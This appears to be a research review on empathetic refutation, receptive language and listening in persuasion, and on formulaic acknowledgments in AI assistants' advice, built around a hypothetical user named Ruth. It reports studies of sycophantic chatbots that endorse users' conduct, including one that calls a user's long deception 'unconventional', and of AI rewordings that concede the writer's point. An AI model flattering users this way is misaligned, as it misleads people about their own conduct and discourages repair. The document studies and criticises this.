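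Later papers have overstated the evidence. Fasce and colleagues write that, in earlier research, empathetic messages outperformed non-empathetic refutations on support, compellingness, trust and openness, but only the difference in support was significant. In *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026) credit doctors trained in the method with increasing appointments in Romania, but the increase was not significant.

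### What health workers learn from the method

A correction helps only if the doctor makes it. Holford and Mäki (2025) asked 347 health workers and medical students in Britain and Finland to read six short consultations. Some read consultations that demonstrated and explained the empathetic method, and the rest read consultations that contained only facts about vaccines. Everyone then wrote replies to two arguments against vaccination.

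People who had read about the empathetic method had 4.57 times the other group's odds of including an affirmation. They were not significantly more likely to correct the misconception, and few people in either group tried to find out the reason for the patient's concern. Both groups found the arguments equally hard to refute. People seem to learn affirming phrases much more easily than they learn to explain why a claim is wrong.

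This would be a problem if teachers judged the method by how empathetic its users sounded, because a nurse can learn to say "I can see why you'd worry about that" without learning what to say next. Reading a few examples is very little training, though, and the researchers suggest that people need practice.

Holford, Anderson and colleagues included role-play practice in their training sessions for British health workers, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. In the first of two studies, they randomly assigned 61 people to this training or to an existing session on communication. Participants' confidence and readiness to answer misconceptions rose in both groups, with no significant difference. In the second, 98 people took the new training and their confidence also rose, but there was no comparison group. Neither study measured effects on patients.

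### Corrections on other subjects

Research on social media also suggests that a correction's tone matters less than its content. *Do the right thing*, a 2020 experiment with 610 people, found that corrections reduced false beliefs whether they were rude, affirming or neutral. *You're definitely wrong, maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2020) likewise found that a correction's style made little difference. Some earlier studies had suggested that polite, hedged corrections get more engagement, while others supported direct ones that leave no doubt about what is true.

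These corrections came from strangers on a public platform, where readers may not expect much kindness. Someone who has just told an assistant about a bad day might care more about its tone. But if rude corrections still work on the platform, an affirming opening is unlikely to be essential.

Two Dutch student theses from January 2026 provide a little more evidence. *Efficiency of Empathetic Refutation Styles on Reducing Misinformation Influence* compared three kinds of empathetic refutation with a non-empathetic one among 135 people, and found no significant effect on beliefs, attitudes or willingness to share the misinformation. *Debunking Online Misinformation with Empathy* found no benefit among 128 people who had watched a misleading TikTok video. In both, people trusted the source less when the correction expressed "affective" empathy, which involves sharing someone's feelings. The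 groups were very small and the two designs nearly identical, so this is only weak evidence that emotional language can make a correction seem less credible.

Explanation might matter more than tone. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review from December 2025, people use beliefs to make sense of how events fit together. If a correction removes part of the account without replacing it, they may keep the false version because it at least explains what happened. The review finds that detailed refutation is among the most consistently supported ways of changing false beliefs.

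Ruth thinks nobody mentioned her work the next day because Martin left her name out. If the assistant says only that he did credit her, she still has no explanation for the silence. It would help to add that her name was on a slide he reached after she had left, when half the room may have stopped paying attention. An affirming opening could make her more willing to read this explanation, but it can't replace it.

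### Corrections from chatbots

Chatbots can give each person their own detailed refutation. *Just the facts*, published in 2025, reports an experiment in which 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers varied important features of these conversations in eight ways. The chatbot reduced people's belief in the theory under most of these variations, so its success did not depend on one style of conversation.

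The results for vaccines are less impressive. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV. Neither of the two chatbot styles they tried did better than standard public health materials.

Both chatbots had instructions to begin by acknowledging that parents have many concerns about the vaccine, and to mention the one each parent had rated most important in a survey. This opening mentions the parent's concern but does not affirm it, so it leaves out the second step of the empathetic method. A standard leaflet, which can't single out one parent's main worry, worked at least as well.

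## Does feeling heard make people more open to persuasion?

One line about a parent's main worry may be too little to make anyone feel heard. The evidence so far suggests that when people do feel heard, they think better of the person they disagree with but are little or no more likely to be persuaded. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a common belief among researchers and practitioners that people can become less defensive and consider an argument more fairly when the other person's whole manner shows attention and respect. It notes that few experiments had tested this belief.

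### Which words sound receptive?

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied the language people use to show they are willing to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. Participants wrote replies to someone who disagreed with them on a controversial subject, such as how universities should handle accusations of sexual assault. Readers who disagreed with the writers then rated how receptive each reply seemed, and the researchers trained an algorithm to predict these ratings from the wording.

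The algorithm is much simpler than a chatbot. It looks for features such as hedges and negations, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The first version learned its weights from 543 replies. In *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues later retrained it on 2,860 replies, using ratings from 5,454 readers.

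| Feature | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and acknowledgment | "You are right", "I understand" | about +0.26 each |
| Hedges and signs of opinion | "Perhaps", "I think" | about +0.04 each |
| Positive words | "Great", "not bad" | +0.029 |
| Reasoning words | "Because", "therefore" | −0.004 |
| Negative words | "Terrible", "not good" | −0.006 |
| Open disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.023 |
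| Limiting words | "Just", "only", "simply" | −0.053 |
| Negations | "Did not", "never" | −0.071 |

Suppose the assistant tells Ruth, "Copying in the team wasn't fair to Martin, and you shouldn't have done it." That sentence contains two negations and nothing to offset them. A more receptive version would be, "I understand how galling that was, and I agree that people should get credit for their work. Copying in the team may have been unfair to Martin." The criticism remains, but "may have been" weakens it. Sounding receptive can therefore change what a reply claims as well as its tone.

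Readers only loosely agreed about what sounded receptive. In 60.7% of pairs of replies to the same text, the algorithm picked the one that a particular reader had rated higher, compared with 50% for guessing. Other readers' ratings predicted that reader's preference no better, at 60.6%. The algorithm may have learned about as much as could be learned from the ratings, but no set of phrases will sound receptive to everyone.

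Words such as "because" and "therefore" have the smallest weight of all in the retrained algorithm, so avoiding them would make a reply sound barely more receptive. It might also discourage the writer from giving reasons, which made Dr Jones's corrections more compelling. Both points cast doubt on the advice in *Words that Can Bridge Divides* (2026), Civic Science Fellows' profile of Julia Minson, one of the researchers, which warns that such words can sound condescending to someone who is already defensive.

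### What receptive language does for the speaker

Yeomans and colleagues tested the effects of receptive language in three settings. In the first, 119 pairs of senior American government and non-profit managers spent about 20 minutes discussing by text an issue they disagreed about, such as the death penalty. The managers preferred more receptive partners as teammates, advisers and representatives of their organisation. Both the algorithm's and the partner's ratings of a manager's receptiveness predicted these preferences, but the manager's own rating did not.

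The second study examined arguments between Wikipedia editors. According to *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, Braver Angels' summary of the research, the researchers compared discussions that led to a personal attack with discussions of the same article, similar in length and date, that did not. Editors who wrote more receptively at the start were less likely to be attacked later. But the researchers did not assign writing styles, so the editors who wrote receptively may also have had less provocative things to say.

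In the third study, an experiment, some writers followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm. Readers found these writers more desirable as future partners and rated their messages as more persuasive. These ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind.

Receptive language might also backfire if an opponent takes hedging and acknowledgment as signs of weakness and argues more forcefully. To test this, Yeomans and colleagues asked 729 people to reply to a political statement from the other side, after training about half of them to write receptively. Another 2,328 people, who shared the politics of the original statement, then answered these replies without knowing about the training.

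People who answered trained writers also wrote more receptively (*d* = 0.31), though this effect was only about a seventh of the training's effect on the writers' own language. Less than half of this change came from people using the same features as the writer they were answering. The rest came from different features. For example, someone who read more hedges might respond with more agreement.

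Readers also found trained writers more trustworthy, reasonable and likeable, and were more interested in talking to them again. On a combined scale from 1 to 5, trained writers scored 3.07 and untrained writers 2.52. Readers' opinions of other people who shared the writers' politics rose much less, from 2.17 to 2.25. A replication with 1,787 people, who rated the writers without answering them, found almost the same differences.

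The training covered several habits at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of acknowledgment. In an exploratory analysis, acknowledging phrases accounted for about 12% of the improvement in readers' opinions of the writer, and phrases of agreement for about 27%. The rest came from other features, such as fewer negative words, or remained unexplained. Much of the apparent benefit of feeling heard may therefore come from hearing that the other person partly agrees with you.

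None of these experiments tested whether people's political attitudes changed. The researchers leave that question to future work and note that receptive language may be valuable even when neither side will change its mind.

### Talking to people who are hesitant about vaccines

In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo report five experiments on disagreements about COVID-19 vaccines. They taught some vaccine supporters to write receptively and told others to be as persuasive as possible, then had vaccine-hesitant people judge the writing. In one experiment, the two sides talked live for 15 minutes, and the researchers told both groups of supporters to persuade but trained only one to be receptive.

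Trained supporters seemed more reasonable and trustworthy, and the people they talked to were more interested in their views on other topics. The trained supporters also had a higher opinion of their opponents. They were about as persuasive as supporters who had focused on persuading.

This result suggests that courtesy doesn't weaken an argument, but the two equally persuasive messages may both have persuaded hardly anyone. According to Civic Science Fellows, the researchers were never able to show that receptive language led more people to get vaccinated.

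The example Minson gives in the profile may help explain why. Instead of "You're wrong, vaccines are safe", she suggests telling a hesitant mother that there is a lot of conflicting information, that of course she wants the best for her baby, and that being a parent is a huge responsibility. The mother would probably find this much kinder, but she would learn nothing about vaccines from it. It could lead her to accept them only if it made her more willing to believe whatever she was told next.

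### Separating the listening from the message

Santoro and colleagues tested that possibility in video conversations of about ten minutes between 1,485 Americans and professional canvassers, who normally talk to voters on behalf of campaigns. The conversations were about unauthorised immigration. *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, an announcement from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem (Aharon, 2025), gives the specific question as whether unauthorised immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that American states charge their residents.

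The researchers randomly decided whether each canvasser would tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser would practise high-quality, non-judgemental listening. The Varsity's *can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), a student newspaper article, describes this listening as asking open-ended questions, showing engagement and avoiding judgement. Each conversation therefore included both the story and the listening, only the story, only the listening, or neither.

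Earlier experiments couldn't answer the question because they tested several techniques together. Yeomans and colleagues note that canvassers who exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them had changed attitudes to immigrants and transgender people, but it wasn't clear which part of the conversations was responsible. *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants* has the same limitation. Its 1,108 participants talked to an AI either about immigration, in an emotional conversation that encouraged them to take an immigrant's perspective, or about smartphones. Comparing the two groups can't show whether the AI needed to seem attentive to change attitudes.

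These invented scores show why all four groups are necessary. Each score is a group's average support for the lower fees on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 50 | 56 |
| High-quality listening | 51 | 57 |

An experiment with only the two extreme groups would find a difference of 7 points (57 against 50), and the researchers might credit the listening. The results from all four groups show that the story added 6 points whether or not the canvasser listened well, and that listening added only 1. If listening had made people more open to the story, the story would have had a larger effect in the second row. For example, a score of 63 in the last cell would mean that the story added 12 points with good listening and 6 without it.

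In the real experiment, the story reduced prejudice and changed attitudes to policy, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. Listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the issue, but the story was just as effective without it.

This result is more informative than it would be if the listening had made no impression. Santoro and colleagues had identified three ways listening might aid persuasion: by encouraging thought, improving opinions of the persuader and reducing defensiveness. Their summary reports the first two effects, and the university's announcement adds that people became less defensive. If so, people were no easier to persuade even though listening had all three effects.

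One explanation is that these effects matter less than people assume. Thinking harder about an issue can produce objections as well as agreement, and someone can like a canvasser without trusting their judgement about immigration. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, reached a similar conclusion about another supposed advantage. In eight experiments, sharing demographic characteristics with the other person did not reliably make a speaker more persuasive.

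A story may also be unusually easy to accept from someone who hasn't listened to you, because it is about another person's life and you draw the conclusion yourself. The assistant, however, has to tell Ruth that she treated a colleague unfairly. Being listened to might matter more when the message criticizes your own conduct, but this experiment didn't test that.

The study could also have missed a small benefit. With four groups of about 370 people, its estimate of how much listening strengthens the story's effect is half as precise as its estimate of the story's average effect. A simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a boost of about *d* = 0.29, and adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would raise that chance.

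The experiment also couldn't show whether listening helps a persuader choose a better argument, as asking Ruth about the slides might. What the canvassers heard did not affect whether they were assigned to tell the story.

### Can listening change attitudes by itself?

Other researchers think listening works best when the listener isn't trying to persuade, because people who feel safe stop defending their opinions and notice the weaknesses themselves. In *Listening to Understand* (2024), Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments, three of them with live conversations. People described their views to someone who disagreed and listened well, moderately or badly.

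Participants who had a good listener felt more connected to that person, reflected more openly on their own views and ended up with less extreme attitudes. These results may not contradict the canvassing experiment, because an attitude can become less extreme without moving closer to the listener's. Someone who moves from "strongly opposed" to "opposed" is more moderate but still opposed. The comparison also favored the good listeners, because some of the other participants talked to someone who listened badly, which can itself make people hold their views more firmly.

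Later experiments by the same lead researcher found a more limited effect. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmony in Political Discourse?* that the disagreement in the 2024 experiments was brief and the listener was not a political opponent. They asked Americans to recall or imagine talking to a supporter of the other party who either listened well or did not. Good listening consistently made people feel more open, with large effects in the two experiments that used imagined conversations (*d* = 1.06 and 0.82), but it did not change their political attitudes.

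In the last experiment, people who imagined a good listener nevertheless reported more change in their attitudes than the comparison group (*d* = 0.24). The conversations were imagined, so the answers may mostly reflect what people expect good listening to do. Similarly, people who received sympathy after a distressing film thought it helped them more than it did.

### When AI supplies the receptive words

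Most people don't write receptively without help, but an AI assistant can suggest wording. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested this with 1,574 Americans who discussed gun laws online with someone they disagreed with. In some pairs, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 occasionally offered one person three rewordings of a message before they sent it. One restated the other person's point, one validated the other person's view without agreeing (for example, "I can see you care a lot about this issue") and one only made the message more polite. The sender could use any of the rewordings, edit them or keep the original.

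People accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. Among pairs who received at least one suggestion, the assistant users' partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected. These partners also became more willing to respect political opponents in general, by about 2.5 points, or about 6 points if the conversation lasted long enough for all four planned suggestions. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation higher, though their respect for opponents rose by a similar amount.

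The assistant didn't change participants' views on gun laws. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and found it reassuring, because they wanted to improve political conversations without pushing people towards a particular opinion. But the experiment can't show whether feeling understood makes a strong argument more persuasive, because the assistant did nothing to strengthen anyone's argument.

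The researchers checked that the rewordings kept to the same topics as the original messages, but this doesn't guarantee that they kept the same position. A message can drop its main objection and still be about background checks. The reworded messages contained more phrases of agreement, so part of their appeal may have come from small concessions.

In another project, an AI reworded hostile online replies to sound more receptive, and one example in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (2024) clearly changes the writer's position. The writer had claimed that Democrats hate America, but the AI's version agrees that Democrats and Republicans both love the country. A reader would certainly find that more pleasant, but it concedes the writer's point. If Ruth asked an assistant to make her next message to Martin more receptive, she would need to check that it still included her complaint about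 the missing credit, if she still wanted to make it.

### Rapport or evidence?

When an AI tries to change someone's mind, researchers can control both its manner and its arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence chosen for each person. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

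The AI was also very polite, so its success might have come from making people feel respected. One of the researchers, David Rand, told Nieman Lab that they tested this by instructing the AI to skip the politeness and rapport-building and just present the facts. It worked just as well. Rand guessed that an openly rude AI would do worse.

In *Just the facts*, the effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. The AI remained effective when it kept its answers short, when people knew it aimed to change their minds, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. People who felt persuaded mostly credited its rational, evidence-based approach.

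People's explanations for why they changed their minds aren't always reliable, since crediting the evidence sounds better than crediting kind treatment. The experimental comparisons are stronger evidence, and they agree with those explanations. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a related experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when people believed they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

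These conversations still required the AI to pay attention to what people believed. A general list of facts about the Moon landings wouldn't help someone whose doubts rest on one photograph. The AI could respond to that doubt without calling it understandable. Likewise, an assistant has to read Ruth's message closely to explain why she missed her name on the slides, even if it never mentions her feelings.

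However, being told that a conspiracy theory is wrong is different from being criticised for your own behaviour. Few people feel personally accused when a conspiracy theory is corrected, so rapport may have had little defensiveness to reduce.

### Might the benefit come in a later conversation?

Minson responds to the vaccine result by arguing that a few minutes with a stranger online were never likely to change such a serious decision. A conversation that makes someone willing to talk again may still lead to persuasion later. This is a reasonable objection to nearly all the experiments described here, because people had only one conversation with the other person or AI.

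Some evidence supports the first step, that people become more willing to talk. In Civic Science Fellows' *Julia Minson*, her own account of the vaccine research, Minson reports that when one person had the training, both sides were more willing to interact again. In another experiment, people's willingness to discuss vaccines with an opponent rose by 50% after they learned about receptive language and heard that the other person had learned about it too.

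That figure is worth treating with some caution because the same people rated their willingness before and after reading about a method for improving such conversations, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. They were also considering a conversation in which both sides had the training, which rarely happens outside an experiment. In the experiments on recalled and imagined political conversations, good listening had a small and inconsistent effect on willingness to meet opponents again (*d* = 0.20 overall).

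The good feeling may also fade too soon to matter. Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effect of the suggested rewordings. A more respectful conversation might still help if the next one happens within a few days, or if the two people already know each other.

Even if receptive language makes people more willing to talk again, that willingness leads to persuasion only when the later conversations change minds. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people return after an ordinary conversation and 50 after a receptive one, and that the second conversation changes the mind of one in 20 of those who return. Receptive language would then change an average of 2.5 minds per 100 people instead of 2. The gain would be larger if people returned many times or if the later arguments were better.

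None of the studies described here followed people through several conversations to see whether those who felt heard at first were more likely to change their minds in the end. A proper test would randomly vary how receptive the first conversation was, let people decide whether to return, and then present the same argument to everyone who came back. It would also have to measure the attitudes of those who didn't return. Otherwise, people who had the more receptive conversation might look harder to persuade just because more of the most reluctant among them came back.

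Repeat use alone is a poor sign of an AI assistant's success. The chatbot that endorsed people's conduct in their own conflicts made them less willing to apologise but more likely to say they would use it again. If Ruth returns to an assistant every evening because it understands how she feels about Martin, it has more chances to suggest an apology, but those chances only help if it still suggests one.

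## Do people mistake acknowledgment for agreement?

A suggestion to apologise won't do much good if Ruth thinks the assistant approves of her email. Suppose the assistant begins "That makes sense, anyone would be angry" and then advises her to write to Martin. She could take the first three words as approval of what she did, and the advice as a tip for handling a difficult colleague. Experiments suggest that people do read some agreement into a respectful reply. But when the writer states the criticism outright, a warm tone doesn't seem to keep readers from noticing it.

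### Why polite phrases are ambiguous

People can take a polite phrase literally or as an attempt to spare someone embarrassment. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings* gives the example of a friend with a questionable haircut who asks what you think and hears "It's really unique!" The friend could take this to mean that nobody else has a haircut like it, or that you don't like it and would rather not say so.

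"That makes sense" works in a similar way. It may be the writer's honest opinion or just a courtesy, and "that" could refer to Ruth's anger or to the email. If she wants to believe the email was fair, she has a reason to read the phrase as sincere approval of it.

Softened criticism has the same problem. "Some people might have found the email a bit strong" literally means that a few colleagues mildly objected, but a reader who recognises the politeness may conclude that everyone was appalled. The reader can't be sure which the writer meant.

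Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011) reviewed the evidence on this kind of confusion in *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings* and concluded that politeness takes mental effort to interpret and makes a speaker's meaning less clear, even when the same statement would be clear in another setting. A listener who suspects that a speaker is being polite still has to guess how much the speaker is holding back.

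People are also most polite when the subject is most sensitive, such as when they're pointing out a mistake or a bad choice. Feeney told the National Post that more serious situations therefore leave more room for confusion. The review's examples include pilots in an emergency and doctors helping a patient choose a treatment. In low-stakes situations, the researchers think the confusion can be useful. Unlike your friend, who can't do much about the haircut until it grows out, Ruth can still act by writing to Martin.

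One of the review's suggested remedies is to train people to recognise the tone of voice that often accompanies politeness and treat it as a warning, which wouldn't help with a chatbot's written reply. The review is mainly about softened bad news, so it explains how an acknowledgment could mislead someone but doesn't show how often this happens.

### When a good listener disagrees

Research on listening provides more direct evidence. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 people. In one, 116 students gave their views on campus life over video to an actor who made eye contact, nodded and sometimes said "makes sense" or "OK". Each student then saw a form the listener had supposedly filled in. On every form, the listener reported understanding the student and finding them thoughtful. The forms differed in whether the listener strongly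 agreed or strongly disagreed with the student's views.

The students generally thought the actor had listened well, but they gave higher ratings for attentiveness when the actor agreed. The actors had behaved the same way in both cases, so the students must have revised their opinion of the conversation after reading the form. Ruth might likewise decide that a sincere acknowledgment was empty if the advice goes against her.

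In another study, people recorded their thoughts on a political or social topic and then received feedback. Young (2024) reports in *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* that participants thought a reviewer who agreed but clearly hadn't paid attention had listened better than one who had paid attention but disagreed. Ren and Schaumberg think this happens because people are sure they are right, so they conclude that a listener who remains unconvinced can't have taken in the argument.

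Young describes one exception. Some of the listeners who disagreed also expressed respect for and interest in the speaker's view, and explained in general terms why they saw things differently. Speakers thought these people had listened well, but also took their respectful manner as a sign of partial agreement. Such Science's *When “You’re Not Listening!” Really Means “You Don’t Agree with Me!”*, another summary of the research, also reports that people thought a listener disagreed with them less when the listener acknowledged and affirmed their views.

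This is the closest these experiments come to showing that people mistake acknowledgment for agreement, but it is a single result about opinions. The speakers' inference was also fairly sensible, since in everyday life someone who respects your argument probably is less opposed to it than someone who dismisses it. The result doesn't show whether people who misjudge an adviser this way are less likely to follow the advice.

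Experiments on good listening by Itzchakov and colleagues had similar results. People who had a good listener thought that the listener's attitudes were closer to their own. However, their own attitudes had also become less extreme, so the two may really have become somewhat closer.

People also seem to infer empathy from agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. Across two studies of 586 people in total, readers who thought the chatbot agreed uncritically also tended to find it more empathetic (*r* = 0.34 in both). Flattery and eagerness to please were not linked to empathy in this way. These are correlations, so readers may have inferred empathy from agreement, or agreement from a sympathetic manner they liked.

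The same researchers say it is unclear whether people distinguish validating someone's emotions from endorsing their conduct. The scale they developed doesn't settle this, because none of its eight items is about emotions.

### Warm replies that still disagree

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on AI advice about personal conflicts, including the live conversations and the test of human and AI labels mentioned earlier. In two of the experiments, people imagined being someone in a conflict whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what that person had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, on seven-point scales.

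| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. These messages are closer to behaviour than ratings are, though it is easy to apologise for something you only imagined doing.

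The first experiment in the table matters most here because it varied tone separately from approval. In one scenario, the narrator and their spouse are six weeks into a pregnancy, and the narrator tells their parents at Christmas, at the house of a brother whose wife miscarried three weeks earlier. The neutral disapproving reply opens with "You are in the wrong" and calls the narrator's actions poorly thought out. The warm one begins "Hey there" and gives the same verdict, but acknowledges that sharing such news is usually happy and that the narrator probably didn't mean to upset anyone. It ends with "I'm here for you", a prediction that the narrator will handle things better next time, and a heart.

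A friendly tone probably doesn't cancel out a plain statement that someone was wrong. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people who read warm disapproving replies felt 0.15 points more in the right than those who read neutral ones (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.47), and they were 0.12 points more willing to repair things (−0.18 to 0.43). Neither difference was significant, and even the top of the first interval is less than a quarter of the effect of approval.

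Warmth didn't clearly help either. People who read a warm disapproving reply were no more willing to apologise, although they saw the AI as somewhat more moral and sincere. The researchers conclude that changing an assistant's tone is unlikely to undo the harm of approving replies. The result also suggests that an assistant can disagree without becoming cold.

The experiment can't show what acknowledgment does by itself, because the warm style combined a little acknowledgment with slang, friendliness and reassurance. It also left little room for misunderstanding, because the warm replies told people directly that they had been in the wrong.

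The live conversations come closer to testing acknowledgment, though they weren't designed to. The researchers told both the approving and the disapproving chatbot to stay polite and empathic, for example by acknowledging the user's feelings when appropriate. The disapproving one still left people feeling less in the right, so its empathy didn't cancel the effect of its disapproval, though it may have weakened it. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group who talked to a disapproving chatbot that showed no empathy.

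### Replies that leave out the verdict

Cheng and colleagues left neutral replies out of all three experiments, explaining that when they tried them, people often took them as approval. This may matter more than the main results for ordinary acknowledge-then-advise replies, because advisers trying to be tactful often don't say whether they agree. If the assistant sympathises with Ruth and then suggests a meeting with Martin about credit for the figures, it hasn't called the email fair, but she could easily think it has.

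Trained readers have trouble with such replies too. To check their measurements, the researchers had two students sort AI replies into four groups: explicit approval, implicit approval, no approval and neutral. The students agreed on only 49% of the replies, mostly because they disagreed about which were neutral and which implied approval. When the researchers looked only at explicit approval and its absence, agreement rose to 84%.

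An assistant can also approve of someone's conduct while seeming only to understand it. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed and asked whether this was wrong. The AI called the user's actions "unconventional" and suggested they came from a genuine desire to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". It never called the lie acceptable, but few people would decide to confess after reading that answer.

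Stanford University also reports that people found the approving and disapproving AIs equally objective, and takes this as a sign that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable. One piece of evidence for this in the preprint is fairly thin, because most people in both groups didn't mention objectivity when they wrote about their impressions. Only 7% of those who had an approving AI and 8% of the others described it as objective or unbiased.

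In the experiment with human and AI labels, approval made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, especially if they considered the adviser objective. They may have considered the adviser objective because they found the answer convincing, rather than the reverse. But if a neutral manner does make approval more persuasive, an assistant that hides its opinion behind careful phrasing could mislead Ruth more than an openly partisan friend would.

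### When the listener denies the feeling

Leaving feelings out to avoid these misunderstandings has its own risk, because people can become more upset when someone dismisses what they feel. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) found that people who received validating responses had less negative emotion and lower physical arousal than people who received invalidating ones. *The power of invalidating communication* (Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, 2016) likewise links invalidating feedback to emotional, physiological and social signs of threat.

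An experiment described in Ohio State University's *the power of validation in helping people stay positive* is closer to Ruth's situation. Students spent five minutes thinking and writing about a time they had been intensely angry, then described it to a researcher. Some researchers gave validating replies, such as "Of course you'd be angry about that." Others questioned the feeling. The American magazine Guideposts quotes the replies "Why would that make you angry?" and "That doesn't sound like anger."

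Guideposts, which gives the number of students as 307, reports that nearly everyone's mood fell as they recalled the incident. Students who received validation soon returned to their starting mood, while the others felt worse as the session went on.

These experiments give good reason not to tell Ruth that she shouldn't be angry. They provide less evidence about a bare reply, which neither validates her anger nor denies it, because comparing validation with invalidation can't show whether kind words helped or dismissive ones hurt. Most people would be annoyed if a researcher they had just confided in asked, "Why would that make you angry?" The students also received no advice or criticism, so the results don't show whether validation would have made either easier to accept.

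A factual correction can come close to what clinicians call invalidation, which is telling people that they are wrong about their own experience. If the assistant answers Ruth's account with "Martin did credit you", she may take this to mean that she had no reason to be upset. An empathetic refutation avoids this by acknowledging her anger without accepting her version of the meeting.

### Wording that covers only the feeling

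The table shows how the assistant might do this. The middle column gives a reading that would make an apology seem unnecessary.

| Loose opening | What Ruth could take it to mean | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| "That makes sense." | The email made sense. | "It makes sense that you're still angry." |
| "Your reaction is understandable." | It was understandable to call Martin a thief. | "Your anger is understandable. Calling him a thief in front of the team was unfair." |
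| "It's awful that he took credit for your work." | The assistant agrees that he did. | "Thinking he'd taken credit for your work must have been infuriating." |
| "You were standing up for yourself." | A good motive justified the email. | "You wanted credit for your work, but that email was an unfair way to ask for it." |

"Reaction" is a particularly risky word because it covers both what someone feels and what they do about it, while "anger" refers only to the feeling. But naming the feeling isn't always enough. Ruth could still reason that understandable anger excuses an angry email. The second and fourth versions prevent this by following the acknowledgment immediately with a judgment of the email.

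That directness has a drawback, since people tend to rate disapproving replies lower than approving ones. But the assistant can safely criticise the insult and the decision to copy in the team even if it has heard only Ruth's side, because she reported both herself.

None of the experiments described here compared a loose acknowledgment with one limited to the feeling while keeping the criticism the same. The narrower version is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it has not been shown to work. To test it, researchers would need to ask readers both what the adviser thought of the email and whether they would apologise, since a reader who refuses to apologise may have missed the criticism or may have understood it and disagreed.

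Mentioning Martin's feelings might also help. Cheng and colleagues found that approving replies were less likely than disapproving ones to include the other person's point of view, and they suspect this is partly why people became less willing to make amends. They did not test this by adding that point of view to a reply. If the assistant tells Ruth "You're dreading the office today, and Martin may be too, now that the whole team has read that email", she would find it harder to conclude that it has taken her side.

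## How formulaic are AI assistants' acknowledgments, and why do they learn the formula?

AI assistants rarely word their acknowledgments this carefully. When people write to them in distress, most replies restate the problem, validate the feeling and give advice, in roughly that order. Training on replies that people like is probably part of the reason, but researchers have demonstrated only some of the steps by which it could produce this pattern.

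### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared 3,265 AI replies with 1,290 human ones. They divided each reply into tactics, such as paraphrasing or advising, and gave each tactic a letter, so that a reply became a short string of letters. The examples here are for Ruth.

| Tactic | Letter | Example |
|---|---|---|
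| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "You put two weeks into those figures." |
| Validation | V | "Anyone would be angry." |
| Empowerment | E | "You can handle this." |
| Advice | A | "Write to Martin today." |
| Information | I | "Recalling an email rarely works once people have read it." |
| Reappraisal | R | "One bad email won't decide your career." |
| Self-disclosure | not in the template | "The same thing happened to me." |
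| Assistance | not in the template | "I can read your draft." |
| Questioning | not in the template | "Did you see all of his slides?" |

In the smaller of their two studies, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts, as if to a close friend. Three AI models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) wrote 303 replies to the same posts, and human coders labelled the tactics phrase by phrase. The larger study compared a popular Reddit comment on each of 1,000 other posts with replies from newer versions of the three models, and another AI model labelled the tactics.

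In the smaller study, the AI models paraphrased in at least 97% of their replies, validated in at least 90% and gave advice in at least 89%. Questions appeared in only 11% of Llama's replies, 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 1% of Qwen's, so the middle step of Feng's model of advice was nearly always missing.

### Reading the template

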